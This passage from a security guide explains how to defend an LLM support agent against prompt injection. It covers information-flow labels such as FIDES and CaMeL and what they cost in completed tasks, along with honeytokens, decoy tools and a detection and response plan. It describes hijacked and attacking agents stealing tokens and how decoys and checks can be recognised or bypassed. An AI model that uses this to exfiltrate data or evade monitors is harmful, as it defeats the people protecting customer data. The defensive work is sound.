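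The software should also check the other arguments, for example that an amount is a number and that an invoice exists. These checks leave little room for a stolen token. The text of a reply can contain almost anything, but the software can at least remove images and links to outside sites, because their addresses can carry data.

Shell commands are much harder to check than a `refund` call with two typed arguments, which gives an attacker far fewer ways to hide something. Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026), in *Language-Based Agent Control*, criticise permission rules that compare a command's text with a pattern. They report that in March 2026, because of a fault, Claude Code checked only the first of several joined commands against the list of forbidden ones. Such rules can also miss a short program that opens a forbidden file.

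### Writing where an attacker can read

Suppose the agent has a third tool, `add_note`, which adds a comment to a ticket. The developer assumes notes are internal, but the company's website shows them to customers. If a hijacked agent writes a token in a note, the attacker can sign in and read it. General Analysis's theft from Supabase worked this way, and neither a recipient list nor a network block would have stopped it.

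The developer therefore has to know who can read each record after it is written. This may depend on another feature, such as a weekly digest that emails new notes to customers. The simplest fix for `add_note` is to store notes where customers can't see them, in a separate table, and leave `send_reply` as the only way to send text to customers.

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) proposes a general check before every call that writes or shares data. Software outside the model checks whether the data is too sensitive for the people who could see it at the destination. The software also receives the records that the agent's output may derive from, which helps it detect paraphrased or coded copies that a search of the outgoing text would miss.

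### Human approval

A company can also require a person to approve risky tool calls. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) report in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that GitHub Copilot Chat, a coding assistant, runs read-only tools automatically in Microsoft's code editor and requires the user's approval for the rest. They warn of confirmation fatigue, in which people get so many requests that they start approving them without reading.

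Many requests are also hard to read. Zhou and colleagues give an example from Claude Code in which one long command changes folders, edits a setting, runs a test program and saves its output. A developer who wants to keep working will probably click "yes".

If the support agent handles 40 tickets a day and asks three questions about each, an employee has to answer 120 questions a day. Most of them are unnecessary. A €12 refund that has passed the broker's checks can go through without human approval, but a person should approve a €900 refund. The approval request should state the effect ("Refund €900 to customer 4417 for invoice 881?") rather than show the code that carries it out.

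### Labels that follow the data

The software could ask fewer questions if it knew what data each call contained. Information-flow control, a technique much older than language models, attaches labels to data and uses them to decide where the data may go. In the support agent's case, the labels could be:

- Customer 4417's bill: staff and customer 4417 may read it.
- The notes field: only staff may read it.
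- A reply to the ticket: staff and customer 4417 will read it.

A reply based on the bill is fine, because everyone who will see it may read the bill. If the reply draws on both the bill and the notes, its label keeps only the readers that the two have in common:

{staff, customer 4417} ∩ {staff} = {staff}

Customer 4417 is no longer a permitted reader, so the software refuses the call to `send_reply`. In general, if *S* is the set of people who may read some data and *R* is the set of people who can read a channel, the data may enter the channel only if *R* ⊆ *S*. The check doesn't depend on whether the token looks like a password or how the attacker worded the ticket.

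Costa, Köpf and colleagues built this rule into FIDES, an agent design from Microsoft (*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, 2025). FIDES also labels data as trusted or untrusted, and anything derived from both is untrusted. An agent may take a consequential action, such as issuing a refund, only if no untrusted data influenced the decision. The reader rule alone wouldn't stop an attacker from hijacking the agent, but it would limit where the hijacked agent could send data.

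Labels can block harmless messages. Nobody can reliably tell which parts of its context a model used, so a cautious system gives the model's output the labels of everything in the context. Once the agent has read the notes, the system blocks any message it tries to send the customer, even a greeting.

FIDES reduces this problem by hiding data from the model. Suppose a user asks the agent to forward three emails to a colleague. The software stores the emails in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name, `#read_emails_0`. The model passes that name to `send_message`, and the software inserts the text. An instruction in the emails can't have influenced the decision to send them, because the model never saw their text.

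If the user wants a summary, a second model with no tools reads the emails and stores its summary in another variable. If the main model needs a fact from the emails, such as whether one of them requests a meeting, the second model can answer only "yes" or "no". An attacker might cause a wrong answer, but a single word leaves almost no room for an instruction to the main model.

CaMeL, the two-model design that Supabase suggested, is stricter. Its main model sees the user's request but no untrusted data, and writes the whole plan as a Python program (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026, *Can CaMeLs Talk?*). Software runs the program, tracks which values depend on which, and checks the company's policies before each tool call. Data can determine which branch of the program runs but can't add a step. FIDES is more flexible because its main model can choose to read a variable partway through,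 though doing so restricts what the model can do next.

### The cost in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with the model GPT-4o. Attackers succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent and 21 times against FIDES with its label checks switched off. With the checks on, AgentDojo still counted three successes, but the team reviewed them and judged that none was a real breach. The checks had a large effect on harmless tasks:

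| AgentDojo environment | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, label checks | FIDES, label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% completed | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Hiding data in variables recovers much of the loss in three of the four environments, but FIDES still completes only about half as many banking and Slack tasks as an agent without checks. FIDES does better with a stronger model, completing 68% of the travel tasks with OpenAI's o1.

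*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), which introduced CaMeL, reported a much smaller loss. CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent.

Later tests have been far less favourable. In *SecureClaw* (2026), an adapted version of CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks. *Kairos* (2026) also found that it completed fewer than half. Zhou and colleagues ran CaMeL with four 2026 models on AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks. Depending on the model, it completed 4 to 6 tasks with its policies on (24% overall) and 13 to 17 with them off (73% overall), so most of the loss came from the policies, not from splitting the work between two models.

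All three papers propose rival designs, and an adapted CaMeL may perform worse than one its own designers have tuned. Still, a company could lose more than seven percentage points. The loss depends heavily on how strict its policies are and how many of its tasks require the agent to act on what it reads.

Turning off the policies would be a poor way to recover the lost tasks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that with CaMeL's policy checks off, 138 of 141 attacks of one kind succeeded on the model MiMo-v2.5. In two other trials, the user had asked the agent to follow the instructions in a file, so the main model wrote a program that did whatever the file said. With the checks on, every attack failed.

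CaMeL can also use far more tokens than an undefended agent. In *CapLite* (2026), which tested small models, CaMeL used 93,700 tokens per task, compared with 28,000 for an undefended agent. CaMeL let through only 20 of 13,935 attacks.

Kolluri and colleagues argue that these comparisons are unfair to label checks. Researchers usually count a task as failed if a check blocks it, but they let the undefended agent act freely. A careful company would make a person approve that agent's risky calls. If no agent may ask for approval, the ordinary agent completes 24.3% of AgentDojo's tasks with the model o3-mini, FIDES completes 50.1%, and Prudentia, the team's successor to FIDES, completes 59.1%. If agents may ask, the ordinary agent needs about 48 approvals across the tasks it completes, and FIDES needs about 19.

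This is a good argument for using labels at a company that already requires approval before each risky call, since they would spare its staff more than half of the approval requests. At a company whose agent acts without approval, the agent would still complete far fewer tasks with labels.

Prudentia further reduces the number of approval requests by letting the user mark a piece of data as trusted. If an email lists ten tasks, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten tool calls. But the user then has to read the email carefully, because any instruction hidden in it becomes trusted too.

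### Where labels fail

FIDES, CaMeL and Prudentia assume that the user is honest and that only outside data is hostile. This suits an employee's assistant, but the support agent may be talking directly to an attacker. The company would have to label customers' messages as untrusted and check the agent's answers, which FIDES treats as harmless by default. *SPA* (2026) includes such a check on everything the agent displays.

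Labels can also disappear when one agent calls another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL but with no data policies. A database agent fetched information about job applicants, a coordinating agent had it summarised, and a third agent emailed the summary to a colleague. An attacker had hidden an instruction in the database. The first two agents handled it as untrusted data, but the coordinator put the summary into its request to the third agent. That agent treated the whole request as a trusted instruction and emailed the applicants' details to the attacker. To prevent this, the team sends instructions and data between agents separately. In its tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time against agents without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL, and 0.0% when instructions and data were also sent separately.

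Somebody also has to assign the labels. If the company marks the notes field as safe for customers, the software will send customers whatever an employee pasted there. *APPA* (2026) lets data from unlabelled tools pass through intermediate steps and assigns its label later. *Sightline* (2026) tries to work out which inputs influenced each call, so it can drop the labels of the others. None of 34 attack calls got past Sightline's checks, but by the 3/*n* rule, a sample that small is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 9%.

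An agent can reveal a secret through its actions without sending any secret text. Suppose it posts a public warning whenever a customer's confidential report mentions a break-in. The warning may contain nothing from the report, but anyone who sees it learns that a break-in has happened. Costa and colleagues accept this gap in FIDES because closing it would practically mean forbidding every publicly visible action once the agent has read anything confidential.

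## Making and placing honeytokens

If the field allowlist or the refund broker fails, the hosting company may not notice, because a theft through the support agent looks like ordinary work. A honeytoken, such as a fake password, can expose the failure, but only if a system that recognises it or software that searches for it raises an alert.

Much of the practical advice comes from companies that sell related products. Thinkst sells decoy systems and runs Canarytokens, a free service for making honeytokens. GitGuardian sells honeytokens as part of its tools for managing secrets.

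### What makes each type fire

Thieves look for cloud keys, so a decoy makes good bait. Rapid7 (2016) explains how to make one for AWS, Amazon's cloud. The defender creates a user with no permissions, ideally in a separate account, generates a key for that user, and sets an alert on the account's activity log. A thief who tries the key gets an error, and the attempt appears in the log. The key must come from AWS, because AWS would reject an invented key without recording the attempt in the defender's log.

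According to Canarytokens' *AWS API Keys Canarytoken*, Amazon's logging may delay the alarm by 2 to 30 minutes. Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026) describes an attack in which an AI agent went from searching GitHub for secrets to stealing data in five minutes. The agent ran on ARTEX, an open-source framework for testing computer systems by attacking them. AWS's logs also used to miss some uses of a key. Thinkst's *A “Safety Net” for AWS Canarytokens* (2022) describes a second check, which compares the log with AWS's record of when the key was last used.

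A web address used as a honeytoken triggers an alert when anything fetches it, and a hostname triggers one when anything looks it up. In *Plant Honeytokens to Detect Intrusions*, Lenny Zeltser calls web addresses the noisiest type, because colleagues click on links and automated build systems and indexers fetch any address they find.

Bourke and Grzelak point out in *Breach detection at scale with AWS honey tokens* (2018) that a fake database record works only if the defender sets an alert on queries for it. PostgreSQL can't run a trigger when someone reads a row, so the software that runs the agent's tools has to search for the fake value instead.

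A Word or PDF honeytoken contacts a server when someone opens it, but *WiP* (2024), a paper on layered deception, warns that it may fail to do so if the thief reads it offline. An agent's file tool may also extract the text without opening the document in Word, so nothing contacts the server. A fake key in the file's text is a better choice for agents, because the company can search tool results for it.

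| Type | What fires it | What the alarm reveals | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud key without permissions | Someone tries it | Time, source address, what they tried to do | Silent if the thief never tries it |
| Web address | Something fetches it | Time, source address, kind of program | Honest people and crawlers follow links |
| Hostname | Something looks it up | Time, and usually the address of a DNS server, not the thief's | Silent if the thief only reads it |
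| Fake row or column value | The company's software finds it in a tool result or outgoing message | The session, the tool and the ticket | Silent on any route the software doesn't watch |
| Decoy file | Someone opens or imports it | Time and source address | Silent if a program only extracts the text |
| Decoy tool | The model calls it | The session and the arguments | Silent if the attacker uses real tools |
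| Decoy MCP server | A program connects to it | Source address, chosen tool, arguments | The company's own agent may connect |

A source address can show how far a theft has gone. If the address belongs to the support agent's own machine, a hijacked agent probably tried the key. A stranger's address means the key has already left the company. The address rarely identifies a person, since an attacker can rent a server.

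### Decoy tools and servers

Rassul and Rashid add three fake tools to the agent's tool list: `export_all_user_data`, `exfiltrate_data_to_attacker_server` and `system_admin_console`. The tools' descriptions are meant to appeal to an attacker, but the tools only return an error. They chose blatant names so that an honest agent wouldn't call one of the tools by accident.

*Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) uses subtler names, such as `admin_shell` and `internal_debug_console`. The detector fires when the model calls one of these tools or when a text mentions one. Munirathinam claims 100% precision for the calls, arguing that no honest task leads to them. That is an assumption, because the detector has passed only twenty unit tests, which check that the code works but not how agents behave. The hosting company should switch off detection of mentions, since a customer could easily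 trigger a false alarm by writing in about a program called `admin_shell`.

A decoy MCP server catches someone who has broken into the machine where an agent runs, as METR's attacker did. In Zeltser's *Build a Decoy MCP Server to Catch AI Agent Attackers*, the defender adds an entry called `vault` to the agent's configuration file, next to the real servers. An intruder who reads the file and connects sees two tools, `secrets_vault_read` and `production_db_query`. A request for the list of tools means the intruder is exploring. A call to either tool is stronger evidence of intent, and its arguments may show what the intruder wants. `secrets_vault_read` returns a fake AWS key. If that key is an AWS honeytoken, the defender gets one alert from the server when the intruder takes the key and another from AWS's log when the intruder tries it.

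Zeltser recommends names that sound like real internal services, while Rassul and Rashid recommend the opposite. Each recommendation suits its setting. The support agent sees every tool in its list, and its narrow `lookup_record` can't answer some legitimate questions. If the list also contained `production_db_query`, the agent might reasonably try it to find a renewal date. Zeltser's tools can be as tempting as the defender likes because they are on a server that the developer's agent should never contact. However, that agent reads the same configuration file as the intruder and will connect to `vault` in every session unless the developer disables that entry, which Claude Code has a setting for.

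### Placing honeytokens in a database

An invented customer with an unpaid bill would set off the alarm every time an employee asked the agent for a list of unpaid bills. Even a rarely read row can cause frequent false alarms. If 50 employees handle 40 tickets a day each and the agent reads the row for one in every 500 legitimate tickets, the company gets four false alarms a day.

A fake secret in a field that no task needs is much quieter. The company could add a column to its `customers` table:

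```sql
ALTER TABLE customers ADD COLUMN legacy_api_token text;
```

It then fills the column with a different fake token for each customer. The restricted view and the fixed lookup both leave the column out, so a fake token in a tool result means that a control has failed or that somebody has given the agent a more powerful account. If the agent had free access to the table, every `SELECT *` would set off the alarm, which would be a fair warning about the tool but wouldn't help to spot attackers.

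The column can also catch an attacker who steals only customer 4417's row, not an invented customer's. If the tool returns the whole row, the result contains a honeytoken next to the real token, so the alarm can go off even if the model sends out only the real one.

*WiP* describes an experiment by Shabtai and colleagues that shows how many fake rows this kind of coverage might otherwise need. Students played bankers who could earn more by improperly referring customers to a private lender. When fake requests made up 20% of the list, the researchers detected all the loans the students referred. To reach the same share, the hosting company would need 25,000 invented customers, which would ruin its sales figures.

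Planting a different fake token in each place shows where a leak began. If the company planted the same token everywhere and it turned up on a criminal forum, the company would learn only that something had leaked. A different token for each table identifies the table, and one for each customer identifies the row. If the software creates a new token for each session, the token identifies the conversation, even months later.

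An attacker can detect session tokens by comparing sessions, though. *AnonTokens* (2019) gives each recipient of an anonymised dataset different decoy records, and warns that recipients who compare their copies can pick out the decoys, because only the real records appear in both. Similarly, an attacker who sees a different token in customer 4417's record the next day can tell that it is a decoy, since a real token wouldn't change overnight. The values in `legacy_api_token` should therefore stay the same between sessions, and the company can use its own logs to identify which session read them.

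### Where attacking agents look

*Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) tested whether an attacking agent would take bait when it could also reach a real key. The target was a mock service whose debug page leaked its real key. Ghifiardi put a fake key in a backup file and added a decoy service. The agent, which ran on a small model, read the debug page, took the real key and exported the records in six requests, without looking at either decoy.

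Ghifiardi reports the same outcome in two versions of the test, but both used the same random seed and number of tokens, so they are hardly independent. The result still makes sense, because an agent that has found a working key has no reason to keep looking.

Ghifiardi then replaced the real key on the debug page with a honeytoken, which an even smaller model used in 19 of 20 sessions. The task had told the agent where to look, so this doesn't show that an attacker would find the page unaided. In a separate set of sessions, deleting the real key without adding a honeytoken also stopped all 20 thefts, so the benefit of the honeytoken was that it identified the attacker.

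In another trial, an honest agent lost its access by using a planted key from the debug page, even though its instructions contained the correct key. A honeytoken in the support agent's normal path could cause the same problem, especially with a label such as "use this if the other key fails".

Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* reports that GitGuardian's researchers gave an ARTEX agent a simulated code repository containing nine planted credentials, some in configuration files and others in side branches or old versions of the code. The agent had no dedicated secret scanner, and some prompts asked only for a general security assessment. In every run where the agent investigated, it found eight of the nine credentials. It began searching for secrets within 6 to 13 seconds and recovered an AWS key that had been deleted one commit after it was added.

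The article is GitGuardian's own account, and the company sells protection against this threat. It doesn't report the number of runs, how often the agent failed to investigate, or why it missed the ninth credential. But the agent used ordinary search commands, so the result is plausible. The model declined to use the credentials it found, so if they had been AWS honeytokens, none would have fired.

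The two tests suggest different places for bait. A thief who wants one particular thing will probably take the first key that works, so a honeytoken should go where the company has removed a real key. An agent that searches everything will also find bait in old code, where honest staff seldom look, so false alarms there should be rare.

### A seeding plan for the support agent

The hosting company could start with six honeytokens:

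| No. | Honeytoken | Where it goes | What fires it | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fake API token for each customer | `legacy_api_token` column | It appears in a tool result or message, or someone tries it on the company's API | Database administrator |
| 2 | Invented customer's email address | One row of `customers` | An outsider writes to it | Head of support |
| 3 | AWS key without permissions | The agent's machine, where the payment key used to be | Someone tries it | Infrastructure engineer |
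| 4 | Another such AWS key | An old commit in the agent's code | Someone tries it | Lead developer |
| 5 | Decoy tool, `export_all_customer_passwords` | The agent's tool list | The model calls it | Agent's developer |
| 6 | Decoy MCP server, `vault` | The agent's configuration file, disabled for the agent | Something connects to it | Agent's developer |

The company issues its own API tokens, so its login system can recognise the fake ones in the first row. The second row is based on Bourke and Grzelak's suggestion to leave bogus email addresses in a system and watch for spam. The company has to own the address's domain and avoid sending its own newsletters to the address.

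Each honeytoken needs an inventory entry that records exactly where it is, when it was planted, who may legitimately access it and when its owner last tested it. Thinkst's *Canarytokens' new member* (2017) advises giving each token a unique reminder, because an alarm is little help if nobody remembers where the token was. The agent must not have access to the inventory. Each token's owner should be a named person, with a deputy who takes over when that person leaves.

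Zeltser suggests planting two or three honeytokens first and seeing which ones trigger alerts. The company could begin with the column and the first AWS key, then add the rest after a few weeks without alerts. Cost is unlikely to be an obstacle. Thinkst's *Introducing the AWS Infrastructure Canarytoken* (2025) estimates that a set of decoy tables, storage folders and secrets in a company's AWS account typically costs less than $10 a month.

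### Making believable values

The best way to generate honeytokens for the `legacy_api_token` column is to run the program that issues the company's real API tokens and never activate the results. A thief can't tell these honeytokens from real tokens by their characters, because the same program made both.

This doesn't work for secrets that other organisations issue or that people choose. Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, describe a prototype called the Agentic Immune System, which learns from real examples what such secrets look like. For each format, it counts how often one character follows another. It adds random noise to the counts, then uses them to write a fake secret one character at a time, more often choosing characters that are likely to follow the previous one.

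The noise provides differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one real secret can affect the result. Suppose *D* and *D′* are two collections of secrets that differ by a single secret. A process *M* is ε-differentially private if, for every set of possible results *S*,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*]

Including a particular password can make any result at most about 11% more likely when ε = 0.1, but up to 148 times more likely when ε = 5, so ε = 5 gives very little protection.

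The guarantee limits what a thief could learn about a real password by studying the fakes. Chauhan and Revankar acknowledge that it doesn't make the fakes look real. More noise improves privacy but makes the fakes less realistic. A 40-character secret contains 39 pairs of neighbouring characters, so adding it changes the table by 39 counts in total. To hide that change at ε = 1, the noise on each count has to average about 39 in size. If a company has 100 such secrets made of letters and digits, it has about 3,900 pairs across 3,844 possible combinations, so the average count is about one, far smaller than the noise.

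A model that uses only the previous character also can't compute a checksum, which some token formats include. Chauhan and Revankar tested whether statistical measures and a small neural network could separate their fakes from real secrets, but they didn't publish the scores or the value of ε. Their paper is a sound explanation of the method but gives no evidence of how convincing the fakes are.

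Random characters are only part of a convincing secret, because a thief also sees the names around it. PHANTOM, a generator that Weinberg (2026), in *PHANTOM*, proposes, fills a decoy with the organisation's own domain, server names and naming habits. Weinberg measures believability as a weighted sum:

*B* = 0.20 × syntax + 0.30 × fit with the organisation + 0.20 × statistical normality + 0.30 × human acceptance

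PHANTOM's tokens have an average total score of 0.778, compared with 0.576 for generic templates. Weinberg also reports that human acceptance rises from 6.2% to 100%, but no humans took part. A formula estimates their opinion, and a token counts as accepted if its total score reaches 0.65. Calculating the total scores from the published averages gives 0.83 for PHANTOM and 0.43 for the templates. These differ from the published totals, probably because the published totals use the formula's raw estimates instead of the acceptance percentages.

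The test is also circular, because a token gains points for containing the company's names and PHANTOM works by inserting them. The three scanners are simulations, and Weinberg tested only 32 tokens per method. PHANTOM's AWS key identifiers have 17 characters after the opening "AKIA", but a real one, such as the honeytoken in nelson.cloud's *Publishing fake AWS API keys on my site*, has 16. Weinberg's syntax check also expects 17, so it marks the incorrect identifiers as correct.

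A company could run a better test by showing a colleague or a model one real secret it has already revoked and four fakes, and asking which is real. If the testers pick the real one much more often than the 20% expected by chance over many rounds, the fakes need improving.

Vendors disagree with Weinberg about how much this matters. Thinkst uses a language model to name its AWS decoys after a customer's real resources, but says that blending in isn't generally a requirement. In Help Net Security's *Product showcase*, GitGuardian argues that malware that collects credentials isn't very selective. This argument suits companies that sell standard decoys. It is plausible for malware that takes everything it finds, but may be less true of agents. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) cites an attacking agent that recognised open-source honeypots 97% of the time when its prompt listed clues, and 19% of the time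 without them. Zeltser notes that researchers have catalogued recognisable features of the tokens that Thinkst hosts, and suggests that companies facing sophisticated attackers run the software themselves.

For the support agent, the column name probably matters more than the characters in the token. If an attacker guesses from its name that `legacy_api_token` is a decoy, even perfectly realistic values won't help.

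### The chance of catching a thief

Suppose an attacker can see *m* real secrets and *k* honeytokens, can't tell them apart, and steals one at random. There are *m* + *k* candidates, so the attacker takes a honeytoken with probability *k*/(*m* + *k*). If the company's detector misses a stolen honeytoken with probability *b*, Chauhan and Revankar's formula follows:

Pr(detection) = *k*/(*m* + *k*) × (1 − *b*)

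With five honeytokens, three real secrets and a miss rate of 1%, the chance of detection is 5/8 × 0.99, or about 62%. Extra honeytokens make the thief more likely to take one, but if the thief takes only one, they don't make the detector more likely to notice.

A thief who takes more credentials is easier to catch. The chance that two different picks are both real is 3/8 × 2/7, or about 11%, so 89% of such thefts include a honeytoken. With three picks, 98% do. An agent like the one in GitGuardian's test, which collects nearly everything, would almost certainly collect a honeytoken.

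The company would need 30 honeytokens to catch 90% of thieves who take only one secret. Removing real secrets is much more effective. If the company moved two of its three real secrets behind a credential broker, its original five honeytokens would catch 82.5% of these thieves. Moving all three would raise that to 99% and leave the thief nothing real to steal.

The formula fails if the attacker can tell which secret is real. Suppose the agent's instructions contain the line "`lookup_record` logs in with the third password". An attacker can then ask for the third password with no chance of taking a honeytoken. With 500 honeytokens, the formula would predict detection in 98% of cases, but the company would detect none. Chauhan and Revankar call such a clue a deployment error and exclude it from their model. The error is easy to make because an agent often needs to know which credential goes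 with which tool. With a broker, the agent doesn't need to know this, because the model calls the tool without seeing any credential.

Even without a label, the assumption of a random choice can fail. In Ghifiardi's first test, the agent could reach one real key and one fake key, so the formula gives nearly a 50% chance of detection. But the agent reached the real key first and stopped. The formula is useful for comparing designs, but the company shouldn't present the formula's result as a measured detection rate.

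### Upkeep

Honeytokens can be deleted by accident, for example when an engineer rebuilds the agent's machine and loses the fake AWS key, or when a developer tidying the database removes a column that nothing seems to use. GitGuardian argues that a decoy that vanishes unnoticed is worse than none, because the team believes it is still protected. Its product restores missing decoys on laptops at the next synchronisation and lists the machines that have one. GitGuardian has a commercial interest in making manual upkeep seem impractical, and a small company with six honeytokens can check them with a short script.

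The script should confirm that each honeytoken is still in place. The owner should also trigger each one on purpose, perhaps every three months, to test the whole alert process, including whether the alert reaches someone who still works there. The script's exemption from alerts should apply to its account, not to the honeytokens' values, or a thief who takes the same values may also go unnoticed.

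Honest people will also find honeytokens. A developer who comes across an AWS key in old code may try it to see if it still works before reporting it. The company's own secret scanner may do the same automatically. The security team can exempt the honeytokens in the scanner's central settings, but shouldn't list them in a file stored with the code, because that file would show a thief which keys to avoid. Staff should know that honeytokens exist and whom to contact if they find a suspicious key, but they don't need to know where the honeytokens are.

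If the company copies its live database to a staging system, both contain the same fake tokens, and an alarm no longer shows which one leaked. The copying script should replace the fake tokens in the copy with new ones and add those to the inventory. The owner should also replace any honeytoken that has fired, since the attacker may now know it is fake.

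## Detecting a honeytoken and responding to the alert

The hosting company can detect one of its honeytokens when a tool returns it, when the agent tries to send it out, or when somebody tries to log in with it. A later alert is stronger evidence of theft but gives the company less chance to prevent it.

### In a tool result

The software that runs the agent's tools receives each result before the model does, so it can search the result for planted values. Suppose a developer replaces the narrow lookup with one that returns whole rows, and the agent looks up customer 4417. The row includes the fake token in `legacy_api_token`, so the software raises an alert within milliseconds. The alert proves that a control has failed but does not prove an attack, because a legitimate question about a bill would have returned the same row.

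The company can still prevent the leak by withholding the result from the model. The software has to withhold all of it, since removing only the fake token would let through the real one in the notes. The model should get the same "lookup failed" message as for any other error. If the message mentioned a honeytoken, the agent might repeat that to the attacker.

Blocking is too strict for a honeytoken that an agent sometimes reads during legitimate work, such as a fake customer record. The software could instead let the result through but require a person to approve anything the agent sends for the rest of the session. If a tool runs on the model provider's servers, the company can't withhold its results from the agent.

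### In an outgoing call or reply

If the fake token appears in a call to `send_reply`, data from the customer table is being sent outside the company. The token identifies the row, and the session's log records the ticket and the recipient. The cause may be a mistake by the agent, such as pasting the whole row into an answer, rather than an attack. The company should respond to both in the same way at first, because a real token would have reached an outsider in either case.

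The alert doesn't show what data the agent sent out earlier. If the agent had already sent three replies, any of them might contain the real token without the fake one.

The company can stop this transfer only if the check runs before the tool does. A monitor that reads the logs would find the same match only after the message had been sent. Chat windows that display an answer while the model is still writing it have a similar problem, so the software has to check the text before displaying it. Rassul and Rashid check every tool call before it runs, and report that their three kinds of trap together add less than 50 milliseconds per call.

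### When someone tries the key

An attempt to use a planted key proves that a person or program has it, even if it leaked by a route the company wasn't monitoring. The resulting alert doesn't show when the key leaked or what else was taken with it. By then the leak has already happened, so the company can only invalidate any other stolen secrets.

A honeytoken triggers an alert only when the thief tries to use it, which may never happen. Automated thieves tend to test the keys they steal, though. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* describes a campaign in which agents running on ARTEX took keys from exposed AI applications. The agents checked whether each key worked, graded it by what it could reach and added the working ones to a shared pool, which paid for the models that ran the agents. Amazon discovered the campaign because the agents also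 sent requests to its decoy servers, and those requests contained the agents' records of their work.

Current attack tools are also likely to touch a decoy. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre says they "trade stealth for speed" and interact with almost everything they find, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026). The centre warns that later tools may be stealthier.

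If a thief tries one of the hosting company's own fake API tokens, the company's login system can refuse the request and raise the alert immediately. With a fake AWS key, the company has to wait for the attempt to appear in Amazon's log, which can take up to half an hour.

### Matching encoded copies

An agent may change a token before sending it. Base64, hex and URL encoding are standard ways to rewrite data with a limited set of characters, and programs use them constantly, so a token can leave in encoded form even if nobody is trying to hide it. Dreadnode's testing tool therefore converts data to a standard form before it looks for a match. A live check can do the same:

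```
before running an outgoing tool call or showing a reply:
    texts = [every argument of the call, or the whole reply]

    repeat until nothing new appears or time runs out:
        for each text in texts:
            decode any URL-encoded, hex or base64 parts
            add the decoded text to texts

    if time ran out:
        hold the call for a person to review

    for each text in texts:
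        clean = text in lower case, without spaces or punctuation
        for each stretch of clean that is as long as a token:
            if keyed_hash(stretch) is in the registry:
                block the call
                log the session, tool, argument and token number
                alert the token's owner
                stop here

    run the call or show the reply
```

The software has to decode the text before it changes it to lower case, because base64 treats capital and small letters as different characters.

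Two failures in Rassul and Rashid's tests show why the check removes spaces and covers every argument. Llama 3.3 sometimes put spaces in bank account numbers, which made an exact comparison fail. DeepSeek-V3 put stolen credentials in a password-change field that nobody had thought to monitor. Both failures were in a check of approved values, but a search for honeytokens could fail in the same ways.

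The registry contains hashes because the software that runs the agent can recognise a token without storing its actual value. Dreadnode's tool can also work from a hash, so a customer never has to hand over the planted value. If the registry uses ordinary hashes, a thief who steals it can hash each stolen secret and discard any that match. A keyed hash prevents this as long as the key is stored elsewhere, because the thief can't calculate the hashes without it.

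Planted values also need to be long, or ordinary data will match them by chance. Suppose the company gave each of its 100,000 customers a fake six-digit reset code and added the codes to the registry, where they would cover nearly a tenth of all six-digit numbers. If the agent's messages contained 200,000 six-digit invoice numbers a day, about 19,000 of them would match a code. With a random token of 32 letters and digits, accidental matches almost never happen.

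The log entry should record the token's inventory number, not the text around it, because a blocked message may also contain real secrets. Investigators will need the full message, which the software can keep in a separate store that few people can open. The search can't detect a token in an image or one sent a few characters at a time over many turns.

### Why small false-alarm rates matter

Suppose the company runs 10,000 sessions a day and an attacker has hijacked one of them. A detector with a false-alarm rate of 1.8% sounds accurate, but it flags about 180 honest sessions a day. Even if it always catches the hijacked one, only one alert in 181 is real. In general, if *p* is the share of sessions that an attacker has hijacked, *d* is the chance of detecting one and *f* is the false-alarm rate, the chance that an alert is real is

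*dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

The table uses *p* = 1/10,000 and assumes that every detector catches the hijacked session (*d* = 1).

| False-alarm rate | Where the rate comes from | False alerts a day | Chance that an alert is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.28% | MELON, as Rassul and Rashid report it | 928 | 0.1% |
| 1.8% | The example above | 180 | 0.6% |
| 0.79% | Upper limit for Rassul and Rashid's own traps | 79 | 1.3% |
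| 0.01% | A very precise detector | 1 | 50% |

MELON looks for hijacked agents by running each agent a second time with key data hidden and comparing what it does.

If an employee needs ten minutes to investigate an alert, one false alert a day takes little time, but 180 a day would take 30 hours, which is the work of about four people. Those people would almost never find anything and would probably soon stop looking carefully.

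Rassul and Rashid's test produced no false alarms, but it was too small to rule out a rate that would give the company 79 false alarms a day. By the 3/*n* rule, the company would need about 30,000 harmless sessions without an alarm to claim a rate below 0.01%. It has that many sessions in three days, so it can test the detector by running it without blocking anything and investigating each alert.

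The false-alarm rate also limits what the software can do without human approval. Ending one legitimate session a day is a small nuisance, but ending 180 would drive customers away, and no company could replace its database password that often. Automatic responses are therefore practical when a planted token appears in an outgoing message, but not when a detector flags a ticket based on its wording.

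### The response, in order

Suppose the software finds customer 4417's fake token in a reply and blocks it. The company should then take these steps:

1. **Stop the session.** The software refuses any further tool calls and saves the complete record of the session, including every tool result. If the agent has started other agents, it stops them too.
2. **Revoke every real secret within the same reach.** This means everything that the thief could have taken by the same route, whether or not there is any sign that it left.
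3. **Find the text that steered the agent.** An investigator works back from the blocked call through whatever entered the context before it. If the ticket contains hostile instructions, the company keeps a copy as evidence and removes the original from the places where agents can read it.
4. **Check the other sessions that read that text.** They may have leaked real data without touching a honeytoken. The investigator also needs to look for copies of the text in notes that agents have saved for later sessions.
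5. **Replace the honeytoken.** The old value stays in the registry, because an attempt to use it months later would show that somebody had kept or sold the data.

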